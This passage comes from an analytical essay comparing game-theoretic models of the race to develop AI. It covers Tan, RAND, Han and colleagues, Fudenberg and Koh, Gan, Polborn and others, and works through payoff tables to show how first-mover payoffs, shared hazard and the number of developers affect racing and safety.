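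The same change can also favor restraint. Suppose the rival would take longer over safety research and reach a probability of 0.9. With *D* at 200, the player expects to lose 20 by following and only 8 by leading. With *D* at 400, it expects to lose 40 by following and 48 by leading, so it lets its rival go first. Safety improves with research time in Tan's model, but the players compare leading and following at a single moment, with the same π for both, which leaves out a rival that would use the extra time to make its system safer. Part of the disaster cost also remains in the extension of *Racing to the precipice* above, because a runner-up must lower its safety to overtake.

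Tan's players also assume that a rival will deploy if they wait. Suppose instead that a player thinks its rival will deploy with probability *q*, and that both get 0 if neither deploys. When *D* is 200, waiting is worth −40*q*, so the player goes first only if *q* is above 20 percent. When *D* is 400, waiting is worth −80*q*, and the player goes first only if *q* is above 60 percent. A worse disaster therefore discourages a player from going first unless it is sure that its rival will deploy.

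Finally, the damage must fall equally on both players. Tan points out that in a nuclear standoff, a country can avoid the disaster by holding back, so greater potential damage discourages a first strike. A penalty that only the leader pays would have a similar effect. In the original example, a liability of 160 for an unsafe deployment would cancel the advantage of going first. Tan concedes that aligning the leader's incentives with the players' combined interests would take a liability of twice the loss from global ruin, which is more than anyone could pay.

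### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

The race to the bottom under the 90/10 division in the opening example was a prisoner's dilemma because each developer gained by going fast whatever the other did. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, shows that the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma only if the first-mover payoff is large enough compared with the danger.

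In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. One country always develops AGI first and gets *A*, while the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*. The table uses invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 0.2 for *x*.

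| Country 1 | Country 2 | Payoffs if *c* is 10 | Payoffs if *c* is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 74 and 26 | 44 and −4 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 26 and 74 | −4 and 44 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 and 50 | 20 and 20 |

With the lower cost, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With the higher cost, a country prefers the baseline pace if its rival keeps to it, because it gets 60 instead of 44. If its rival accelerates, the country prefers to accelerate too, because it gets 20 instead of −4. The game now has two equilibria, one in which both countries keep to the baseline pace and one in which both accelerate. This kind of coordination game is called a stag hunt.

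The expected gain from accelerating alone is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 24 in the table. If *c* is larger than this, mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Changing the payoffs to 70 for first and 50 for second, with the same total, lowers the gain to 6, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium even when *c* is 10.

A smaller first-mover payoff makes restraint possible in this model but not certain, because each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Once one country accelerates, both incur *c* whether or not the second does too, so *c* doesn't affect the second country's choice, just as in Tan's model. Any advantage to being first is then enough to make the second country accelerate. Tan explains the different conclusions by saying that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas his players are already racing.

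The payoffs in the table also determine how much a country must trust its rival for restraint to make sense. A country expects to do better at the baseline pace if it thinks its rival will hold back with a probability above (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*. With *c* at 40, this threshold is 60 percent under the 100/20 division and 15 percent under the 70/50 division. Narrowing the gap can therefore help even after the game has stopped being a prisoner's dilemma. Countries still need some basis for their trust, and Abraham and colleagues stress the need for ways to verify that a rival is keeping its commitments.

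Their model assumes that a second accelerating country adds no danger, which they acknowledge may be wrong. Suppose it would add another 10 to the shared cost. Under the 70/50 division, accelerating in response to a rival gains a country 6 and costs it 10, so it stays at the baseline pace. If *c* is also at least 10, the only equilibrium is for both countries to stay at that pace. The first-mover payoff therefore does not have to fall to zero to prevent acceleration, if each developer's acceleration adds enough to the danger it faces.

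*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, makes a similar case but compares racing with not building the technology at all. If neither side builds it, both get 0. Otherwise, one side wins *W* and the other loses *W*, unless the winner loses control of its AI and both suffer a disaster. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below 10 percent and a stag hunt when it is above. The post replies to writers such as Hunter Ash, who claims that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent. In this model, a 50 percent threshold would mean the disaster is no worse than winning is good.

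Here the threshold depends on how much winning improves on the status quo, not on the cost of losing. Compensating the loser without taking anything from the winner would therefore leave the threshold unchanged, while halving the winner's gain would lower it from 10 percent to about 5 percent. But in the RAND model, somebody always builds AGI, and raising the second country's payoff makes restraint easier. The best way to reduce the first-mover payoff therefore depends on whether the aim is to slow the technology or to stop it.

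The post argues that many decision-makers already take the danger seriously enough for restraint to be possible. It cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, and vaguer remarks from other AI executives. A commenter objects that the gain from winning could be as large as the loss from disaster, especially for leaders who hope that AI will greatly extend their own lives. Public remarks are also weak evidence of how a government would weigh that gain against that loss. Restraint also requires both sides to be worried enough. If one government puts the chance of disaster at 15 percent and the other at 5 percent, the less worried one gains by building, regardless of what its rival does. If the more worried one expects this, it does better by building too.

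## Races that continue: when developers hold back together

AI companies race repeatedly, releasing one model after another. Each sees what its rivals did last time and can match their restraint or haste. A smaller reward for being first can therefore have an effect that it doesn't have in a single race.

In the opening example, moving from a 90/10 division of the prize to 70/30 changed nothing, because both developers still went fast. Suppose now that another race follows each one with probability *δ*, and that a disaster destroys only the current prize. Both developers are careful until one goes fast, after which both go fast in every later race. Under the 90/10 division, a developer that breaks this truce gets 72 once instead of 50, but then gets 30 instead of 50 in each later race. Keeping the truce pays if

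50/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 72 + 30*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

so another race must be at least 52 percent likely. Under the 70/30 division, going fast alone pays only 56, and a probability of 23 percent is enough. A cut that was too small to matter in one race can therefore make a lasting truce possible. It doesn't guarantee one, because going fast every time is still an equilibrium as well.

### A long race with a prize at the end

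A truce is harder to keep if one early lapse can decide who wins a very large prize. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a race between two developers. Reaching the goal takes *W* rounds of safe work. In each round the developers split a benefit *b*, such as sales of intermediate products, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish also wins a final prize *B*, which the two share if they finish together.

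Working safely costs *c* per round. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and works *s* times as fast. But a developer that is unsafe throughout has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out all its winnings. In each round, it also has a probability *f* of being found out and losing that round's benefit.

Some developers are always safe and some are always unsafe. Conditional developers are safe in the first round and then copy their rival's last move. Developers tend to imitate those that earn more. Here, one strategy prevails over another if it earns more per round in a population split equally between the two.

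Suppose first that the final prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. A safe developer wins half of *B* against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins all of *B* against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, and it wins *s* times as soon if it avoids disaster. Safe play therefore prevails if ½ is greater than (1 − *p*) × *s* × 3/2, or

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

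Safe play earns the developers more as a group whenever the risk *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, a lower threshold than the one above which safe play prevails. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5), the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, safe play prevails and is also better for the group. Between the thresholds, unsafe play prevails although all would earn more by being safe, which is a race to the bottom. Below 33 percent, unsafe play prevails and earns the group more. With five developers instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent.

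Conditional play doesn't change these thresholds. A conditional developer falls behind in the first round and never catches up, so its unsafe rival still takes *B*. Retaliation can only reduce the rival's share of the much smaller benefits along the way.

Retaliation is more effective if the goal is so distant that *b* matters much more than *B*/*W*. With Han and colleagues' values of 4 for *b* and 1 for *c*, an unsafe developer takes 2.4 per round from a safe rival but only 2 from one that has become unsafe too. Conditional play then prevails over unsafe play if

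*p* > ½ − (*b* − 2*c*)/(2*b*(1 − *f* ²)).

With no chance of exposure, this threshold is 25 percent, while developers that are always safe prevail only above 64 percent. Part of the difference comes from a questionable assumption in Han and colleagues' payoff formula, which assigns no disaster risk to the conditional developer even though it is unsafe in every round after the first. Including the full risk raises the threshold to 50 percent, so conditional play still helps, but much less.

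*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies the game through both simulations and a laboratory experiment. The simulations likewise favor unsafe play when private risk is low and conditional play when it is high.

### When only the final prize falls

When the final prize, *B*, dominates the race, neither threshold depends on it. Cutting *B* therefore has little effect until it is small enough for the other benefits to matter. The table shows how far *B* has to fall, using Han and colleagues' full formulas and their values (*W* = 100, *s* = 1.5 and *f* = 0.5). Each percentage is the disaster risk above which the heading is true.

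| Final prize *B* | Safe play earns the group more | Always-safe play prevails over unsafe play | Conditional play prevails over unsafe play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33% | 77% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 69% | 71% |
| 200 | 33% | 47% | 53% |
| 100 | 33% | 33% | 43% |
| 50 | 33% | 20% | 33% |

Suppose the disaster risk is 60 percent. With a prize of 10,000, a developer facing a safe rival earns 60.5 per round by being unsafe and 51 by being safe. With a prize of 1,000, being unsafe still earns more, at 6.5 compared with 6, but with a prize of 200 it earns only 1.7, while being safe earns 2. Always-safe play begins to prevail when the prize falls to about 430, almost 96 percent below 10,000.

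A very small prize can also discourage haste that would have left developers better off. If *B* is 50 and the risk is 25 percent, two unsafe developers earn 1.4 each per round and two safe ones earn 1.25 each, yet always-safe play prevails over unsafe play.

In this model *B* is both the prize and the first-mover payoff, because a developer that finishes second gets none of it. Han and colleagues do not consider a divided prize, but their formulas extend to one easily. If the loser receives a share *k* and the final prize dominates, safe play prevails when

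½ + *sk* > (1 − *p*) × *s* × (3/2 − *k*).

Sharing the prize is much more effective here than shrinking it. Splitting it 90/10 between winner and loser lowers the threshold from 78 to 69 percent, about as much as destroying nine-tenths of the prize does. A 60/40 split lowers the threshold to 33 percent, the point where safe play starts to earn the group more, so the race to the bottom disappears.

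### When penalties cost innovation

Han and colleagues warn that regulation can do harm when the disaster risk is low. Suppose the goal is distant and the risk is 20 percent. If unsafe work is never exposed, two unsafe developers earn 1.6 each per round, compared with 1 each for two safe developers. If monitors expose unsafe work 80 percent of the time, unsafe developers earn only about 0.6, so safe play prevails. Developers are then safer, but each earns 1 per round, 0.6 less than without monitoring.

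Developers can also be too careful for their own good. In a distant race without monitoring, conditional play prevails at any risk above 25 percent, but safe play earns the group more only above 50 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking between these thresholds. The gap depends on the assumption that retaliation carries no disaster risk. If it carries the full risk, both thresholds are 50 percent.

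These warnings are based on a narrow measure of welfare, the developers' average earnings. It leaves out customers who might gain from faster progress and bystanders whom a disaster might hurt. Two equally profitable models could therefore warrant very different rules. No one in the model learns from releasing an unsafe system either, so the innovation lost to penalties includes only speed and saved expense, not the value of experimentation.

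The value given to speed is also doubtful when most of the earnings come from the final prize. Because Han and colleagues average earnings per round, winning the prize 1.5 times as fast counts as winning 50 percent more. That exceeds the 40 percent gain from timing in the earlier example, which was already unrealistically large. If developers cared only about their total winnings, rushing together would bring the same prize with more risk, so unsafe play would never be better for the group, however low the risk.

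Results also depend on the assumption that every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the same race on different networks. Unsafe play hardly changed when each developer had the same number of rivals, but it became much less common when a few developers had far more connections than the rest. The researchers suggest that regulators could influence an entire industry through a well-connected minority. But their simulations included at least 100 developers, so the result may reveal little about the handful of companies at the frontier of AI.

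### Pacing without a finish line

AI companies may be in a race with no finish line, and they can adjust their speed continuously. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two such companies would pace their work without a government forcing them to, as several AI executives urged in September 2026.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, full speed. Its capability *A* is the sum of its past progress, so a year at full speed adds one unit. The world can safely handle capability up to a threshold, which rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a shared risk of disaster, which stays level or rises with distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

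Until then, a firm earns

exp(*αA* − *βA′*),

where *A′* is its rival's capability. The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate *β*. Fudenberg and Koh assume that *α* is larger than *β*, so both profits grow when the firms advance together.

Both parameters affect the first-mover payoff. A lead of *G* multiplies the leader's profit by exp(*βG*) and the laggard's by exp(−*αG*), compared with a tie at the same frontier. Developers therefore gain more from keeping a rival behind when *β* is high and lose more from being behind when *α* is high.

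Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, tied firms race up to the safety threshold and then keep pace with it at speed *g*. If they are somewhat above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may wait for the other firm or build a larger lead first.

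Which strategy can last depends on the hazard. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ*, there are three cases:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, and firms tied at the threshold cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- If *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

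The first cutoff compares racing together with pacing together. If both firms race, they advance faster by 1 − *g*, which raises their profit growth by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Racing is worthwhile only if the hazard is smaller than this gain. The second cutoff applies to a leader whose rival never slows down. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α* but avoids the hazard. When the hazard is larger than the lost growth, slowing down for a while is worthwhile even though the rival keeps racing.

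In the middle case, each firm would rather pace if the other did, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in the stag hunt described earlier. The firms must also start pacing early enough. If safety is already too far behind, even firms following the pacing strategy will race, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

### Two ways to lower the payoff

Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs imply what changes in *α* or *β* would do under a constant hazard, though they do not examine such changes themselves. In the table, *g* is 0.5, the discount rate is 10 percent a year and the other values are invented. In the first row, a firm that is one unit ahead earns 17 percent more than its rival. In each of the other rows, this advantage falls to 15 percent.

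| Change | *α* | *β* | Hazard at which pacing becomes possible | Hazard above which racing stops being an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 2% a year | 5% a year |
| Lower *β* | 0.10 | 0.04 | 3% a year | 5% a year |
| Lower *α* | 0.08 | 0.06 | 1% a year | 4% a year |
| Lower both | 0.09 | 0.05 | 2% a year | 4.5% a year |

Lowering *β* makes pacing harder. If the hazard is 2.5 percent, the firms can pace in the first row but only race in the second. When a rival's progress does a firm less harm, racing together becomes more profitable, so both firms have less reason to hold back. Lowering *α* has the opposite effect because it makes progress itself less profitable.

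Policy could lower *β* by protecting a firm's income from its rival's progress, which long customer contracts or specialization in different markets would do. It could lower *α* by making extra capability less profitable for the firm that has it, perhaps by restricting how firms can use their most advanced models. A flat tax on profits lowers neither, since it takes the same share at every level of capability. A suitably progressive tax lowers both in the same proportion. If it lowered them by a fifth, the cutoffs in the first row would fall to 1.6 and 4 percent, which favors pacing.

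These results are less certain if the hazard grows with distance from the threshold. The cutoffs then apply to the average hazard over the whole race, weighted by the profits at stake. Lowering *β* makes joint profits grow faster, which gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years and raises the average hazard. If safety advances quickly, this increase in the average hazard can outweigh the rise in the first cutoff and make pacing easier. Lowering *α* can backfire for the same reason.

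Reducing contest sensitivity is closest to the last row of the table. Near a tie, it lowers *α* and *β* by equal amounts, so it removes some racing equilibria without making pacing possible at a lower hazard. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* calculates how far two firms might go before both stop, assuming that a firm that stops can never restart. In one example, the limit is about 3.5 units of progress when contest sensitivity is 1, and 2.5 when it is 0.5. When sensitivity is zero, the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, but the limit is still 1 because better technology makes the market more valuable.

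### Hidden progress

Pacing depends on each firm noticing when the other speeds up. AI companies often use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a case where capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a lag *L*. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond. If *g* is 0.5 and the lag is one year, that lead equals half a year of full-speed progress.

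If the hazard is below the first cutoff, pacing is impossible, however short the lag. If it is above the second cutoff, pacing is possible, however long the lag, because the danger alone deters a firm from racing. Between the cutoffs, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough.

With a constant hazard of 3 percent, the longest lag that permits pacing is 4.8 years in the first row of the table. It rises to 11.2 years when only *α* is lower and to 6 years when both are lower. When only *β* is lower, no lag permits pacing. These times depend on the invented growth rates. If every annual rate, including the hazard and the discount rate, were ten times as high, the limit of 4.8 years would fall to less than six months.

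Lowering *α* can therefore partly make up for poor monitoring, while lowering *β* makes good monitoring more important. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models. In *Racing to the precipice*, knowing a rival's capability could lead closely matched teams to cut safety. In a race that continues, this knowledge also lets a firm respond to its rival, which makes slowing down less risky.

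Faster detection does not always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects its rival might never stop. If trust is low and firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster. Somewhat faster detection can initially make matters worse, because a firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first. Once detection is fast enough, a firm can stop first and expect its rival to follow soon.

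### What the firms cannot choose

Cooperation between firms isn't always safe. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some conditions in the middle region, firms can earn more by taking turns to race above the safety threshold than by pacing at it. They cooperate by holding back during each other's turns, but they keep endangering themselves and everyone else. The firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the wider damage.

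Their model also leaves out new entrants, the direct cost of development and any uncertainty about where the safety threshold lies. Han and colleagues leave out moderate levels of safety and the possibility that accidents delay the goal by damaging public trust.

The most important omission in Fudenberg and Koh's model is any choice over how fast safety advances. The threshold rises at rate *g* whether the firms race or pause, so slowing capability work always gives safety time to catch up. The model therefore assumes the third premise of the case for a smaller first-mover payoff, that putting less effort into speed leads to more safety.

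Firms that slow down could move their chips and researchers to safety work. If that raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 while they paced, pacing in the first row of the table would become possible at a hazard of 1 percent instead of 2. But they could also save the money, or find that safety researchers need more advanced models to study. If that lowered *g* to 0.25, pacing would require a hazard of 3 percent.

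## The prize, the shared hazard and the number of developers

Impatience and the hazard externality also push developers to hurry, and a smaller first-mover payoff reduces neither. Gan calculates how much each of the three forces contributes in an illustrative race between three labs. Other economists have studied how the danger changes with the number of developers and their budgets, and they disagree about whether another competitor makes the race safer.

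### What a month of delay has to save

Gan's race starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. If the labs use half of their total computing power for capability research, the race takes 18 months. A disaster at any lab wipes out the value of all the labs.

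If there is no disaster, every lab keeps a business of equal value and one lab also wins a prize. Lab *i*, which finishes after *Tᵢ* months, wins with probability

*pᵢ* = exp(−*κTᵢ*) / Σ exp(−*κTⱼ*),

where the sum covers every lab. If the contest sensitivity *κ* is zero, the prize is a lottery, and if it is very high, the first lab to finish almost always wins. Gan sets *κ* at 0.075, so a lab that is a month ahead of two level rivals wins 35 percent of the time instead of 33. A lab that is a year ahead wins 55 percent of the time.

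The prize share *π* is the fraction of the industry's total value that goes to the winner as a prize. Gan assumes it is one half. With three labs, the winner then gets two-thirds of the total and each loser gets a sixth. If *π* were a quarter, the winner would get half and each loser a quarter.

If all three labs are level and one finishes a month sooner, its chance of winning rises by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth 1.5 times the lab's expected payoff, so that payoff rises by 2.5 percent. At a discount rate *r* of 0.25 percent a month, receiving income earlier adds another 0.25 percent, for a total gain of 2.75 percent.

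The lab weighs this gain against the danger. If all three labs take a month longer, the cumulative hazard falls by an amount that Gan calls the value of a month. If only one lab takes longer, the hazard falls by a third as much. A lab therefore accepts the delay only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent. For *N* labs, this hurdle is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

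With Gan's numbers, the first term is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent, of which 0.25 is discounting and 0.5 is the hazard externality. The second term, the contest for the prize, is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, the hurdle is only *r*, because no lab gains an advantage when all of them speed up together and the rule accounts for the whole reduction in hazard.

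The table shows where the labs end up. The duration in the third row comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Situation | Hurdle, percent a month | Computing power for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.25 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest sensitivity is halved | 4.5 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Labs count the full hazard of their own speed | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
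| Contest sensitivity is zero | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Research falls far more than speed does. The labs' computing power doubles every six months, so a lab that starts slowly has much more computing power when it reaches the later stages.

Halving *κ* has the same effect on the hurdle as halving *π*, because the hurdle depends only on their product. The second row therefore also applies when the winner's share falls from two-thirds to one half.

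Labs in Gan's model respond much more smoothly to a smaller payoff than teams in *Racing to the precipice*, where cutting enmity from 1 to 0.01 had no effect on two level teams because the smallest lead decided the race. Gan's labs are also level, but a small lead only slightly improves their odds, so a smaller reward for winning weakens the temptation to speed up. When Gan doubles *κ*, so that arriving first counts for much more, the labs put 95 percent of their computing power, the most they can, into capability research, and a slightly smaller prize no longer slows them. That case is closer to a race for a decisive strategic lead than to the present market for AI models.

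### How much of the danger comes from the contest

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 percent. Removing only the contest lowers it by 63 points, or 91 percent of that reduction. This may not mean that the first-mover payoff causes nearly all the excess danger.

However, the contest's share of the gap depends on the order of removal. If the labs first start to take the full hazard of their own speed into account, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the contest then lowers it by another 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders.

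The results differ because the two forces multiply each other. The contest raises a lab's private gain from a month's speed by 2.5 percent, and this becomes 7.5 percent in the hurdle only because the lab counts a third of the hazard. Five of the 7.5 points therefore arise only when both forces are present. Labs would devote 3.1 percent of their computing power to capability research without the hazard externality and 0.33 percent without the contest, compared with 50 percent in the race that both forces produce together.

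The relevant figure is 91 percent for a government that can change the first-mover payoff but can't hold labs responsible for the harm they might do to others. It would be 39 percent if strict liability already made each lab take that harm into account. The two policies are partly substitutes, so adding up their separate benefits would overstate their combined benefit.

### How far to trust the numbers

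Gan's percentages describe a hypothetical scenario. The 18-month race, the three labs and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the prize share and the 50 percent research share. The contest's 7.5 points are only the remainder needed to make the labs race at that speed, so they are large mainly because the assumed danger is large.

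The contest matters less when the estimated danger is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a racing lab's hurdle is only 1.7 percent a month, and about one percentage point of that comes from the contest. Removing the contest before the hazard externality closes 69 percent of the gap with a common rule, while removing it after the externality closes 20 percent. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap, so the hazard externality is now the more important cause.

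If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, labs would spend more than half their computing power on capability research even if the prize were awarded by lottery. At 10 percent, another month of delay by all the labs would reduce the hazard by only 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent needed to outweigh impatience and the hazard externality. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for catastrophe, although these do not assume a full-speed race. Because labs act on the danger they believe in, a smaller first-mover payoff might hardly slow them if their leaders privately believe the risk is that size.

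Some other inputs matter less. When Gan varies the length of the full-speed race from 9 to 36 months and holds contest sensitivity fixed, removing the contest first still closes 91 or 92 percent of the gap.

The fixed safety effort is a more serious limitation. A lab that cuts capability research gives the freed computing power to its customers, and safety research still gets 5 percent. Danger falls because safety research continues for more months before the labs reach each new level of capability. Gan assumes that a year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the hazard at every later level. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong their exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

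The model therefore assumes much of the third premise, that less effort on speed leaves more safety. It probably understates how much computing power labs would move into safety if they were free to choose, because serving customers adds nothing to their payoffs. But labs also respond to safer technology by taking more risk. When Gan makes safety research 25 percent more productive, the danger at the original speed falls from 75 to 63 percent. The labs then raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, which brings the danger back up to 66 percent.

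### When another developer makes the race worse

In Gan's model, two labs devote 11 percent of their computing power to capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. With three labs, the share rises to 50 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 75 percent. With four or five, the share reaches the maximum of 95 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent. The share rises because each additional lab is another rival to win the prize from, and because each lab's own restraint removes a smaller fraction of the industry's danger.

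In these calculations, every new lab has its own computing power, so a larger industry also has more resources in total. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead divide a fixed pool of money and computing power among the firms. Each firm splits its share between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed and less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of disaster. Merging firms would have the opposite effect.

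Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an invented example, a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and every firm loses 150 in a disaster. When the risk of disaster is 30 percent, reaching AGI first is worth 70 − 45, or 25. If competition drives the risk up to 50 percent, it is worth 50 − 75, or −25. A firm still races because it expects −75 if a rival builds AGI instead. Tan found this trap for two players, but here the number of firms determines whether they fall into it.

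UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, suggests that this could explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A simpler explanation is also possible, because an executive who thinks disaster is unlikely and the benefits are enormous would also build AI and might want rules to make it safer. We therefore can't infer from what executives say and do which side of the critical number the industry is on.

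The effect of money on safety depends on the number of firms. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they also lower the risk when AGI arrives, because a firm can add safety work without giving up speed. Once the number of firms passes a critical point, more resources raise the risk. A tax on computing power could therefore make a race among many firms safer and a race between two or three more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

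The type of competitor matters as well as the number. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some environments, even though it adds a competitor. According to UChicago Harris, such a developer would offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private firms to be more careful. These benefits depend on the public developer staying cautious, which a government worried about a foreign rival might not allow.

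### When another developer makes the race safer

A year earlier, Polborn's solo paper *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its system. Looser restrictions make the system more competitive, but also more likely to cross an unknown threshold and cause a disaster for everyone. The danger depends only on the least restricted system.

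All developers therefore end up equally reckless. The boldest developer sets the danger for everyone, so a rival with tighter restrictions could loosen them to match and improve its odds of winning without adding to the danger. The level of restriction they all adopt depends only on the developer that most wants to win. A policy that lowers the first-mover payoff for four developers but misses a fifth, more eager one would change nothing. This makes the fourth premise, that policy can reach every developer that matters, very hard to satisfy.

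Suppose each developer loses 1 in a disaster and gains *v* by winning. Polborn recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, at first thought even defeat by the Nazis was better than any chance of ending mankind, which corresponds to a *v* of zero. Compton later agreed to go ahead if the chance was no more than about three in a million.

A developer's odds of winning depend on its boldness raised to a power *a*, which is the contest sensitivity. If *a* is 3, a developer 10 percent bolder than its only rival wins 57 percent of the time. If *a* is 30, it wins 95 percent of the time. Suppose the chance *P* of disaster rises in proportion to boldness. Polborn finds that no developer gains from a slight further loosening when

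*P*/(1 − *P*) = *a*(*N* − 1)*v* / (*N*(*N* + *v*)).

With *a* at 3, *v* at 0.1 and two developers, the right side is 0.3/4.2, which gives a 6.7 percent chance of disaster.

This formula covers only small steps. With three or more developers, a developer can gain from a large jump in boldness even when it would not gain from a small one, so the table uses Polborn's exact condition, under which no developer gains from a jump of any size. The table shows the chance of disaster in the safest equilibrium.

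| Developers | *a* = 3, *v* = 0.1 | *a* = 30, *v* = 0.1 | *a* = 30, *v* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% | 27% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% | 26% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% | 24% |

Two developers are the worst case in every column, as Polborn claims, but adding more reduces the risk by less than the formula implies. With *a* at 30 and *v* at 0.1, the formula alone would give a risk of 32 percent for five developers, rather than 38 percent.

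In this model, changes in the contest affect the risk far more than extra competitors do. Halving the value of winning lowers the risk for two developers from 42 to 27 percent, and reducing *a* from 30 to 3 lowers it to 6.7 percent. If the contest is sensitive enough, however, even a trivial prize leads everyone to drop all restrictions. Dropping all restrictions is also always an equilibrium, because one developer's caution is useless if the others take none. Polborn assumes that developers would settle on the safest equilibrium available.

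### Why the models disagree

Gan and Polborn both find that a small step ahead improves a developer's odds by less when it has many rivals. Two evenly matched developers each have a good chance of overtaking the other, but if there are ten, each starts with a 10 percent chance of winning, and a slight advantage doesn't raise it much. They disagree mainly because they treat the danger differently.

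In Polborn's model, each developer bears the full disaster however many developers there are, and any developer that moves ahead of the rest raises the risk for all by the full amount. Another competitor therefore makes moving ahead less tempting but doesn't reduce the expected harm from it. In Gan's main case, each lab contributes 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so adding a fifth lab lowers the share of the other four and gives them less reason to be careful. When Gan instead gives every lab a fixed amount of danger, the racing hurdle is 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.25 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three, each lab becomes slightly more careful, as in Polborn's model. But there are also more labs that could cause a disaster, and the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five labs.

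The choice between these models therefore depends on what kind of disaster is most likely. Polborn's assumption is better if the danger comes from the world's most advanced system and the other labs add little to it. Gan's is better if any of several labs could lose control of a system or have its model stolen, because the risks then add up. Polborn's result also assumes that the most eager developer's desire to win stays the same as the number of developers grows, but a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally reckless, whom all the others would then match.

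Polborn's model leaves out budgets, and the only drawback of restrictions is that they make a developer less competitive. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, safety and speed draw on the same scarce resources. Their warning about dividing the pool of resources applies when money, chips or researchers are the constraint, as they clearly are for AI companies. Breaking up a large lab would probably resemble that case, while adding a new lab with fresh capital would be closer to Gan's.

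### Who enters the race

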